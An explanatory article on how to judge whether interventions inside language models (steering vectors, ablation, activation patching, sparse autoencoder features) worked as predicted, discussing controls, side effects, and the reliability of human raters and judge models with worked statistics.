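# How to judge whether an intervention on an AI model worked as predicted

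## What an intervention is and what would count as success

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers to produce a working system, but they don't know what the system has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". To narrow it, researchers form theories about how a model works internally. They test a theory with an intervention, which is a change to something inside the model, and observe what happens to the model's behaviour. Whether the intervention "worked" depends on what the theory predicted and on who or what judges the result.

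### Layers, activations and three ways to change them

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. An initial step turns each token into a list of numbers, a series of stages called layers each compute new lists from the previous ones, and a final step turns the last lists into logits. The lists at a given layer are the model's activations there. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the activation for one token is a list of 4,096 numbers. We can picture this list, written h below, as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is useful because most of the theories at issue are about directions in that space.

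Steering adds a fixed arrow to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that sets how much of v to add. A negative α subtracts v. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) built such a vector for politeness by the common method. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts, one high in politeness and one low, recorded the activations for both at a middle layer, and averaged the 50 differences. Subtracting cancels whatever the two halves of the pairs have in common, and the hope is that politeness remains.

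Ablation takes something away. The crudest form sets a component's activation to zero. Another sets it to its average over many texts, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. To remove one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

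h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, uses a variant that has an adjustable strength and subtracts only where the activation points the same way as v.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Take two prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and saves its activations, then runs the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run) and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the model now leans towards "Rome", the copied activation carried something about the landmark. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score:

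score = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)

F is some metric, often the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. If the Rome logit minus the Paris logit is −4 in the corrupted run and +1 after the patch, the score is 5. A high score means the activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Testing whether the model needs the activation means copying its value from the corrupted run into the clean one to see what breaks. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two components can each do a job alone, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one changes nothing.

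Many of the directions that researchers steer or ablate come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at a time. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, give typical sizes of 16,000 to 65,000 features for small models and up to 16 million for large ones. The features have no names at first, so people or another language model label them afterwards ("references to Paris", say). To intervene, a researcher changes one feature's value and converts the features back into an activation. The label is a hypothesis about the feature. Even if it predicts very well which texts activate the feature, this does not establish what the feature does in the model's computation, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability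 Claims to Generalise*.

### One theory, five predictions

"This direction represents politeness" is a theory, and nobody can observe it directly. What people can observe is whether its consequences hold. At least five follow:

1. Adding the vector makes the model's answers more polite.
2. Subtracting it makes them less polite.
3. A greater steering strength has a greater effect.
4. Abilities that have nothing to do with politeness, such as arithmetic, stay as they were.
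5. A random vector of the same length, added in the same place, does not do the same.

The change in politeness is the target effect, meaning the change in behaviour that the theory predicts. Any other change, such as worse arithmetic, is a side effect. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes its target and nothing else. The random vector is a matched control, meaning an intervention of the same size, applied at the same place, that lacks the property that matters according to the theory. Matched controls do not have to be vectors. *Seeing Through Circuits* compares steering on the connections that supposedly carry a behaviour with steering on the same number of connections elsewhere in the network.

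Strength and sign are easy to test together. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) varies α over positive and negative values and includes a run at α = 0. The model always picks the highest-scoring next token, so differences between the outputs come from α rather than chance. The run at zero also shows whether the copy of the model under test differs from the system that produced the original answers.

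The prediction about strength should state the range of strengths it covers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark in which adding the vector at a late layer made the target concept appear more and more as strength increased, while adding it at an early layer made the concept appear more at first and then less. So a politeness curve that turns down at high strength does not refute the theory. But a researcher who sets the end of the range after seeing the curve can protect almost any theory from refutation, which is one reason to write predictions down beforehand in a preregistration.

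A side effect is measured by subtracting the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tallied which side effects twelve steering methods and benchmarks had checked. Eight covered fluency or performance on general tests, two covered a behaviour closely related to the target (one of these is also among the eight), and three covered no side effects.

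An everyday demonstration, in which somebody adds a vector and shows the outputs before and after, tests whether adding the vector raises politeness but leaves the other four predictions untested. Bhalla and colleagues cite "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model with a Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, as a striking demonstration without systematic measurement. People tend to move quickly from such demonstrations to claims about how the model works. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual inference, which is that because steering vectors can control honesty, harmlessness and refusal, their success suggests that the model encodes such properties, at least roughly, along single directions.

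Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods can establish, using 186 claims from 50 papers. In their scheme, a steering experiment supports the claim that changing one thing changes another, while saying that something "encodes" or "represents" something else is a stronger claim. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overclaims. Language models did most of the annotation, and the scheme ignores hedges elsewhere in a paper, so the figure measures loose wording and does not show that half the findings are wrong.

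### How the vector can work and the theory be false

Length is a simple explanation to check first. Polite sentences tend to be longer than rude ones ("Would you mind closing the door?" versus "Close the door"), so much of the average difference between polite and rude prompts may be a difference in length. The same method can produce a length vector. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses one built from pairs of verbose and terse texts, along with a sentiment vector built the same way. Joshi and colleagues make the general point using honesty and formality as an example. If the two vary together in the contrast pairs, we can't tell from the pairs which one the vector represents.

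Raters may well also score answers as more polite when a vector merely shortens them, because a shorter answer leaves less room for a rude remark. Evaluators therefore need to measure length in every group of answers they compare. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), two of three steering methods made one model's answers modestly longer as the strength rose, and the third did not lengthen them. The baselines differed far more in length. In the compassion experiment, the aligned (well-behaved) baseline averaged several hundred tokens, while the malicious baseline and the steered answers were both much shorter. To compare the internal effects fairly, the analysis had to rely on the first 50 tokens.

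An intervention can also score well because it damaged the model. In the patching example above, Rome minus Paris was −4 in the corrupted run. Suppose a patch carries no information about the Colosseum but disrupts the computation so much that the model rates both cities as equally unlikely. The difference would rise to 0, giving the patch a score of 4, nearly as high as the real patch's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this problem and advise checking the scores of the two answers separately. Similarly, a politeness vector may score well on a scale from rude to polite because it makes the model too incoherent to be rude.

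These checks miss subtler failures. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering works by recreating the internal state a model is naturally in when it does a task. They gave models prompts with worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer taught the task. Then they added a steering vector built from correctly matched examples. They measured its effect against the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. The vector achieved 82% of that gain for translation in a Llama model and 54% for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model, so steering worked by the standard of a demonstration.

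But copying in the natural activation itself, at the one layer where the vector was added, produced almost none of the gain (−1.5% in Llama and 1.4% in Qwen). The steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, and they produced only 1.7% and 0.7% of the gain when shrunk to natural size. The full-size vectors therefore did not restore the model's ordinary state at that layer. The test covers one task and one layer per model, both picked because steering worked well there, and the natural state might be spread over several places. Still, the vectors did produce the target effect, and restoring the natural state at that layer does not explain it.

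The same paper includes a case where the stronger claim holds. The experimenters trained a model to track a changing state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards one fixed answer could not produce that pattern. Showing this required a task with known rules, which politeness does not have.

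Even if a politeness vector passes the checks on length, damage and size, it might not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath made a second vector for each trait by a different method, taking the direction in which the activations vary most. The two politeness vectors pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.32 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen (1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle). Yet the resulting texts differed in politeness score by only 0.09 and 0.25 standard deviations, the second slightly above the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behaviour alone does not justify saying that a vector represents a concept.

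Their stronger claim, that different vectors give identical outputs, does not fit their own appendix. In that test, they added a second vector to the politeness vector, equal in length and at a right angle to it. This changed Qwen's outputs substantially, moving the logits by 52.95 units compared with 53.14 for steering itself, but it barely changed the politeness classifier's score. The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that measuring only politeness cannot identify which of many vectors the model uses.

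### Useful is one thing, true is another

An intervention can be useful even if nobody can correctly explain why it works. In the user study *From Attribution to Action* (2026), all eight participants used steering to correct two faults in a model, a gender bias and a weakness to misleading written words, even in cases where they had not identified the fault or the component responsible. Conversely, the state-tracking experiment is good evidence about a mechanism but has no obvious practical use. A true theory of politeness might also be of little use to someone who can just ask the model to be polite. Bhalla and colleagues found that simple prompting worked better than interventions on internal features, which often made the text less coherent.

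Researchers disagree about how far an intervention's usefulness counts as evidence that the explanation behind it is true. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging explanations by the decisions and repairs they make possible. They argue that practical success is itself evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than a quirk of the analysis. Replying to a similar view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a theory only if it rules out other explanations that would also have succeeded. Their argument is stronger, at least for theories about what a direction represents. If a random vector made the model just as polite, the theory that the direction represents politeness would fail, even though adding the direction would still make the model polite. Testing the explanation therefore requires a matched control,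 while someone who only wants a tool should compare it with prompting and check carefully for side effects.

Researchers need a way to evaluate the model's outputs to judge whether an intervention worked. People can rate the outputs, or a judge model (a language model asked to score another model's outputs) can rate far more of them. Researchers can also measure performance directly by counting correct answers or tokens, or by reading logits. Studies often combine these methods. For example, Bhalla and colleagues had a Llama model score coherence, then compared its scores with those of human raters and a rule-based grammar checker.

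Different predictions have to be judged in different ways. Counting correct answers shows whether arithmetic suffered, but a person or a model has to read the text to judge whether it is polite. Even a simple count requires decisions about which outputs to include. *Steering Under Compression* measures reasoning length as the median number of tokens in outputs that did not fail, and counts failures separately. Steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, and failed outputs can be unusually long, so including them could have made a model that had broken down look like one that was reasoning at greater length.

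## Judgments by human raters

Whether a text sounds polite or angry depends on how readers take it, so the obvious way to test a politeness or anger vector is to ask readers. Steering papers have mostly used automatic classifiers or judge models instead. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk et al., 2026) is one large exception, with over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. In other papers, human ratings usually come from small side studies meant to show that a judge model can be trusted.

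### Steering six emotions

Diallo and colleagues built one vector for each of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They ran about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments through a Llama model and, for each emotion, subtracted the average activation for the other categories from that emotion's average. They added the vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, while the model answered 19 prompts such as "Describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s".

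This gave 48 texts per prompt, six of them identical because a strength of zero adds nothing. Each participant rated all 48 texts for one prompt, in random order. They scored each text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. Ten people rated each text.

Perceived intensity rose with strength for five of the six emotions. The exception was surprise, which fell slightly.

| Emotion | Mean rating, unsteered | Mean rating at 0.35 | Effect of strength | Strength × target emotion | Reliability of one rater |
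|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.43 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.223 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.24 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.33 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

The fourth and fifth columns give effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings that a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value of 0 means the factor has no effect, and 1 means no variation is left unexplained.

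The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, in a sentence about steering strength, but these figures measure the effect of the target emotion. The disgust figure, for example, shows how much disgust ratings differ between texts steered towards disgust and texts steered towards other emotions, averaged over all strengths. The effect of strength is averaged over all target emotions, including those that aren't expected to raise disgust ratings. The theory predicts that disgust ratings rise with strength only when the vector is the disgust vector. The interaction between strength and target emotion, in the fifth column, comes closest to testing that. By this measure, disgust and fear responded most, and surprise hardly at all.

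All these effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001), even the ones for surprise. With 190 people rating 48 texts each, a tiny difference can be significant, including one in the wrong direction.

Comprehensibility fell as steering strength rose, with an effect size of 0.488, larger than the effect of strength on any emotion. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, where the texts were still almost as clear as unsteered ones. But at that strength the five emotions that responded had risen by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. Most of the rise in disgust came above 0.15. At 0.25 disgust reached 4.54, but comprehensibility had dropped from 5.83 to 4.66. At 0.35 disgust was only slightly higher, and comprehensibility had fallen to 2.77. The trade-off was better for fear, which was rated 4.03 at 0.25 with comprehensibility still at 5.22.

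Participants scored every emotion on every text, so the ratings also revealed side effects. The anger vector raised anger from 0.91 to 3.10, but it raised disgust almost as much, from 0.70 to 2.68, which ratings of anger alone would not have shown.

### How much noise is in one score

The best-known small check of a judge model against human raters was done for *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for making a model work a given concept into its answers. The judge scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five people each scored 30 steered answers. Their scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's.

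Suppose that each score is the sum of a value on which raters agree and the rater's own error, and that the errors are independent and have the same spread. The correlation between two raters is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from the agreed value. If the correlation is 0.57, the other 43% comes from the individual rater's taste, mood or carelessness. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, which is plausible for a scale from 0 to 2, the error has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √0.43, or about 0.5. One rater will therefore often give a 0 or a 2 to an answer that the average rater would give a 1.

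Averaging helps quickly. With a correlation of r between single raters, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.57, the mean rating has a reliability of 0.73 with two raters, 0.87 with five and 0.93 with ten. Averaging also raised reliability in the emotion study, from 0.43 for one person's disgust ratings to 0.87 for the mean of ten people's. The abstract reports high reliability (0.71 to 0.87), but this range is for means of ten people's ratings and excludes surprise, for which the mean of ten had a reliability of only 0.28.

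Yang and colleagues cite AxBench's two correlations to support using the same kind of judge, since it agreed with people (0.58) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.57). This is a low standard. Under the same assumptions, a judge that reproduced the human consensus perfectly would correlate at √0.57, or about 0.75, with any one person. The judge is roughly as good as one extra person if its 0.58 is an average over individuals, but worse than a typical person if 0.58 is its correlation with the mean of all five. Adding people also cancels out their individual errors, whereas running the same judge on more texts repeats any bias it has.

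Thirty answers are also too few to estimate the correlation between raters precisely. For one pair of raters, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with true values from about 0.26 to 0.77. Combining several pairs narrows that range somewhat, but hardly enough to distinguish 0.57 from 0.58.

The check also covered only six methods on one model at one layer, but Yang and colleagues rely on it for 23 methods, two models and prompts in five languages. They kept the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but their concept prompt is worded differently. AxBench requires "stronger and more natural integration" of the concept for a top score, while their prompt only requires the concept to be "clearly and effectively incorporated". The difference may not matter much, but nobody checked the new version against human ratings.

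### A larger check, and where it disagreed

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) includes a more careful check in its tests of a new steering method. Twenty-three people rated 296 answers produced by four steering methods and an unsteered model on ten AxBench concepts. The five ranked in the same order by average human score as by average judge score. The new method averaged 1.01 out of 2 from both the human raters and the judge, while the runner-up averaged at most 0.66 from either.

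Agreement on single answers was much weaker. The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.548 for both the concept and relevance, but only 0.194 for fluency. People gave 77% of answers the top fluency score, while the judge gave 59% of them a 1. The human scores averaged 0.33 points higher.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the gap to people being more lenient, and note that scores bunched at the top of a scale lower a correlation. Both explanations are reasonable, but some of the gap may also come from a difference in instructions. The human raters had instructions to ignore lists, headings and other formatting when scoring fluency, and the judge's prompt had no such clause.

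How much the gap between human and judge scores matters depends on the claim. Human raters and the judge ranked the methods in the same order, which is enough to support a claim that one method beats another. But a claim that steering leaves fluency intact depends on the fluency scores themselves, and the raters and the judge disagreed on those.

Of the 296 answers, 202 had only one rater. A single annotator can consistently apply a rule of their own, such as giving full marks for "references to islands" to any answer that mentions an island in passing. Without a second score to compare, readers can't detect this from the data. A paper that relies on one annotator throughout has this problem for every item, and reporting more items does not help.

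The other 94 answers each had two or more raters. Raters gave exactly the same concept score, which measures the target effect on a three-option scale, 54.8% of the time. This was the lowest agreement of the three scores. Fluency scores matched 71.1% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance. Two people who each gave top marks 77% of the time without reading the answers would both give top marks in about 59% of cases.

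Diallo and colleagues report closer agreement, with an average correlation of 0.776 between human ratings and an automatic emotion classifier. The abstract describes this as agreement on text quality, but the calculation uses ratings of emotional intensity. For each emotion, it compares eight averages, one for each intervention strength, taken over all participants and prompts. Averaging removes most of the noise, and any two curves that rise with strength will correlate well.

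Such a correlation can be high even when the classifier and human readers disagree about which emotion is stronger. For anger, the correlation was 0.758, but the anger vector raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while raising its disgust score for the same texts from 0.2 to above 0.5. Human readers saw slightly more anger than disgust.

### What raters know and what they see

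People in experiments tend to look for the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that prompt this. A rater who knows that a text is supposed to express disgust may, without meaning to mislead, find disgust in a sentence they would otherwise have passed over. The usual protection is blinding, which means hiding from raters anything that would reveal which answer the researchers hope for.

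The participants in the emotion study knew that it concerned emotions in written texts, but not which emotion each text was meant to show. They scored every text for all six emotions, so the scoring task revealed little about the intended one. But they read 48 answers to one prompt, including the same unsteered text six times, and some of the others were full of disgust or barely readable. Many participants probably guessed that someone was varying the strength of something in the texts.

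If participants had moved every slider further on the stranger texts, surprise ratings should have risen with the rest, but they didn't. So demand characteristics are unlikely to have caused the effects, though they could have exaggerated their size.

Raters in the study by Xenos and colleagues had to know the concept because they scored how much of it appeared in the answer, but they did not know which method had produced the text. They scored fluency first, seeing only the answer, then relevance, with the instruction shown, and finally the concept. They could not go back to earlier scores, so knowing the concept could not influence their fluency scores.

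The instructions for the concept score were less neutral. They told raters that the concept may have been "deliberately pushed" into an answer about something else and that this was expected. Steering on this benchmark puts the concept where it does not belong, and Xenos and colleagues added a clarification of this kind because raters otherwise marked answers down for that. It is fair to define what a score means, but the clarification also tells raters what the study is about. Without it, ordinary readers evidently found these answers worse than the scores suggest.

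Two features protect the comparison between methods. Unsteered answers went through the same screens, so a general eagerness to find the concept would have raised their scores too. Before starting, each rater also had to give a 0 to an unsteered answer unrelated to the concept shown, under a preregistered exclusion rule. However, the design cannot hide damage to the steered answers. A rater who sees a sentence repeated three times may well guess that the model was tampered with and look harder for the concept. Asking about a second concept that nobody had steered towards, as the six emotion scales do in effect, would show how often raters find concepts that steering did not add.

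Neither study showed raters a steered text next to its unsteered version. In the emotion study, each rater saw both versions among their 48 texts, which cancels out differences between generous and strict raters but makes the manipulation easier to guess. Xenos and colleagues never showed a rater two answers to the same instruction. This hides the manipulation better, but differences between raters then affect the comparison.

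The results also depend on which texts the raters see. A researcher who shows people only the ten best examples learns only that good examples exist. Neither study did this, but both excluded some cases beforehand. Diallo and colleagues chose a version of Llama that had responded well to steering in preliminary tests, and left out strengths above 0.35 because the text often became incoherent. Xenos and colleagues excluded concepts such as punctuation marks because they considered successful steering towards them indistinguishable from broken text. They also ran each method only at the settings that had scored best with the judge, so people never checked the judge's scores at other strengths.

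A study's conclusions can be limited more by the number of texts than by the number of raters. The emotion study has 190 participants but only one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength, so every average rests on 19 texts. Having ten people rate the same text gives a better estimate for that text only. The statistical analysis treats the participants as the sample, so it supports conclusions about other readers but gives much weaker support for conclusions about other prompts.

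### Perceptible, but for what reason?

The emotion study shows that readers notice the change, which automatic scores alone could not have shown. The change also depends on which vector the model receives. At a strength of 0.35, the disgust vector produced a disgust rating of 4.86 and the fear vector produced one of 1.18, so a strong intervention alone does not make text sound disgusted.

The ratings don't show what a steering vector changed. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts staying the same, but in their own example the facts change. The unsteered family of the 1980s has bacon for breakfast and plays board games after dinner. With the anger vector, the parents can't afford a washing machine and the father spends his evenings drinking beer in front of the television. With the sadness vector, he works long hours at a factory for little pay. Readers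 may correctly rate these versions as angrier or sadder, but their scores would be the same whether the vector had altered the tone, the plot, or the model's tendency to write like an unhappy Reddit user.

More raters, however careful, could not have told Venkatesh and Kurapath which of their two politeness vectors, if either, the model uses, because all the raters would have been reading the same output.

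## Ratings by language models

Few research groups could pay people to rate as many texts as a large steering benchmark produces. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested each steering method on 500 concepts in each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google). They used 10 instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths, and each answer received three scores, for a total of 840,000 scores per method. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that cost $0.15 per million input tokens.

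### How AxBench scores an answer

The judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, using a different prompt for each. It writes a short explanation before each score, which worked much better than asking for the number alone. Wu and colleagues also tried a single prompt for all three scores, but the judge then usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction.

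The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of (1, 2, 2) give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and (2, 1, 1) give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. The only possible overall scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.

An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept, but only 1 to an answer that scores 1 on everything. The harmonic mean gives the first answer 0. It also gives 0 to answers that abandon the task. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report that a model steered towards China recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The judge gave this answer a 2 for the concept and a 0 for the instruction. Strings of related words that don't form sentences similarly fail on fluency.

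The rule is much less effective against bad answers that are fluent and on topic. Under the instruction prompt, the judge rates only whether the answer is on topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", so a wrong answer can get full marks for instruction. An answer can also score well when the concept is just tacked on at the end. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model steered towards alcohol how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so 1.5 overall. This is partly due to the concept prompt, under which the judge must disregard logical coherence but reserve the top score for "more natural integration".

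The score also doesn't depend on what the unsteered model would have written. If the concept is positive sentiment, a cheerful answer scores well even if the answer would have been just as cheerful without steering. Because the answers stop at 128 tokens, the score doesn't reflect whether the text would deteriorate later.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench is best known for finding that simple methods steer better than sparse autoencoder features. The last column of the table follows from the scoring rule. An answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such answers is between half the mean score and the mean score.

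| Method | Mean overall score (0–2) | Answers without a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering method that the paper introduces) | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 8–17% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 8–16% |

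At least 83% of the answers steered with sparse autoencoder features therefore failed completely on at least one of the three questions. But the cause may be inaccurate labels rather than the features themselves. Language models wrote most of the labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public website of sparse autoencoder features. A feature labelled "rental services" that reliably makes a model write about cars scores 0 for the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. They also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best separated texts containing the concept from texts without it, but this did not help.

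Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They then kept the feature-tag pairs that gave the best predictions. With these pairs, features from several sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

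Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each feature, but they wrongly describe AxBench as using one strength for all of them. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each method and concept, using five instructions to choose it and the other five to test it. The rebuttal uses 20 instructions per feature, which makes the choice less noisy, but separate strengths can't explain the improvement because AxBench used them too.

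A more important difference is which concepts each paper tests. AxBench tests every method on every concept in a list. The rebuttal searches many features and many tags for the best-matching pairs, so it shows that some features steer well, but not that a researcher who wants a particular concept will find a feature for it. The new tags are also simpler than the old labels, and prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original paper, which used the harder concepts, and LoRA might well have scored higher on the new tags too.

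The rebuttal concedes that its features still do not fully match prompting on the overall score. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a kind of controlled damage, which they say makes steering less useful in production. They also could not steer a Llama model well with the same approach. They see features as useful for research, because a feature that produces the topic on its label gives causal evidence that the label is right. Their results support this for the selected features. On the concept score alone, most of the gap between features and prompting closed.

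Both that evidence and the tuning depended on the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each feature's strength to maximise the judge's overall score, with cross-validation (choosing on some answers and reporting on others). They also adjusted two settings of the labelling method by hand to raise the judge's concept score, using one layer and seven of the eleven forums. They did not use the second layer or the other four forums for this, so good results there did not come from fitting the settings to particular features. But the same kind of judge scored the held-out answers, so if the tuning exploited a quirk of the judge, the held-out scores would be higher too.

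### Does the judge look for keywords?

While reading the outputs, Jørgensen and Hansen noticed a possible quirk in the judge, which sometimes gave a 0 for the concept to text that was plainly related to it but did not contain the label. A model steered towards "ornithology" wrote a life of Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. Another, steered towards "training", drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. Both outputs got a 0. The drinking warning, which included the word "alcohol", got a 2.

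These examples suggest a preference for keywords but do not establish how common it is, because Jørgensen and Hansen picked out the failures by hand. Some of the zeros are defensible, such as the 0 for "spain" given to a code comment that is in Spanish but not really about Spain. In one counterexample, song lyrics full of pole positions and starting grids got a 1 for "formula-1" without naming it.

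If the judge does prefer answers that contain the label word, it favours interventions that make a model repeat that word over those that change what the model writes about. This matters when testing any theory that a direction represents a concept, because a vector that only raises the probability of the word "alcohol" would score well. Researchers could test for this preference by replacing the label word in high-scoring answers with a synonym and having the judge score them again.

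### Two judges and 72 conditions

A common way to check a judge is to compare its scores with a second judge's. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o-mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 72 conditions combined nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, with two ways of finding a steering vector, two ways of applying it and two Gemma models. Both judges scored the same outputs with the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.22 and Gemini's 0.40.

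The paper gives several measures of agreement, and they seem to contradict each other. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, was 0.84. It doesn't depend on how steep or high the line is, so it would be 1 if one judge always gave half the other's score.

Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23. It is usually calculated as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

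Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same condition. Chance disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no better than random pairs of scores. Gemini's scores were higher on average, so they differed from GPT-4o-mini's even where both judges ranked the conditions in the same order. Alpha rose to 0.85 when Jafari and colleagues standardised the scores by subtracting each judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

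The paper's headline figure is an intraclass correlation of 0.78 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.86), the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between conditions rather than disagreement between judges. One form of this statistic, called absolute agreement, counts a constant offset between judges as disagreement. Another, called consistency, ignores it. Jafari and colleagues describe theirs as absolute agreement, but their own numbers show that it is the consistency form. Let B be the variation between conditions (as a mean square) and E the variation left after removing both the differences between conditions and the average difference between judges. For two judges,

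consistency = (B − E) / (B + E) = (F − 1) / (F + 1), where F = B / E

The paper reports F = 8.02, so (F − 1) / (F + 1) = 7.02 / 9.02 = 0.78. The absolute-agreement form would be much lower, and the published figures imply that it is about 0.4 if alpha was calculated in the usual way. They also imply that the offset of 0.18 is larger than the typical standard deviation of one judge's scores, which is roughly 0.13.

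So the ranking of conditions may be trustworthy even if a fixed threshold is not, but only for conditions whose scores are well apart. If a researcher counts steering as successful when the score exceeds 0.3, the average condition would pass with Gemini as the judge and fail with GPT-4o-mini. The meaning of an improvement of 0.1 also depends on the judge, because the gap between the correlation of 0.84 and the consistency of 0.78 implies that one judge's scores were spread about one and a half times as widely as the other's.

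A threshold can also stop being valid when the judge model stays the same. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, chat template, scoring instructions, sampling method, the code that extracts the score and the software that runs the model. Under this definition, changing any of these creates a new judge. A researcher who uses AxBench's judge but rewords its prompt therefore can't assume that a score of 1 still means the same thing.

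Judgments that sort answers into categories have the same problem. In *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma model classified steered answers as refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish. The steered models were from another family, and the judge received only the request and the answer. The judge agreed with a simple search for refusal phrases on 85.2% of 28,400 answers to harmless requests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. But the judge counted 46.3% of the answers as refusals, while the phrase search counted only 34.4%. The judge may be closer to the truth, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.

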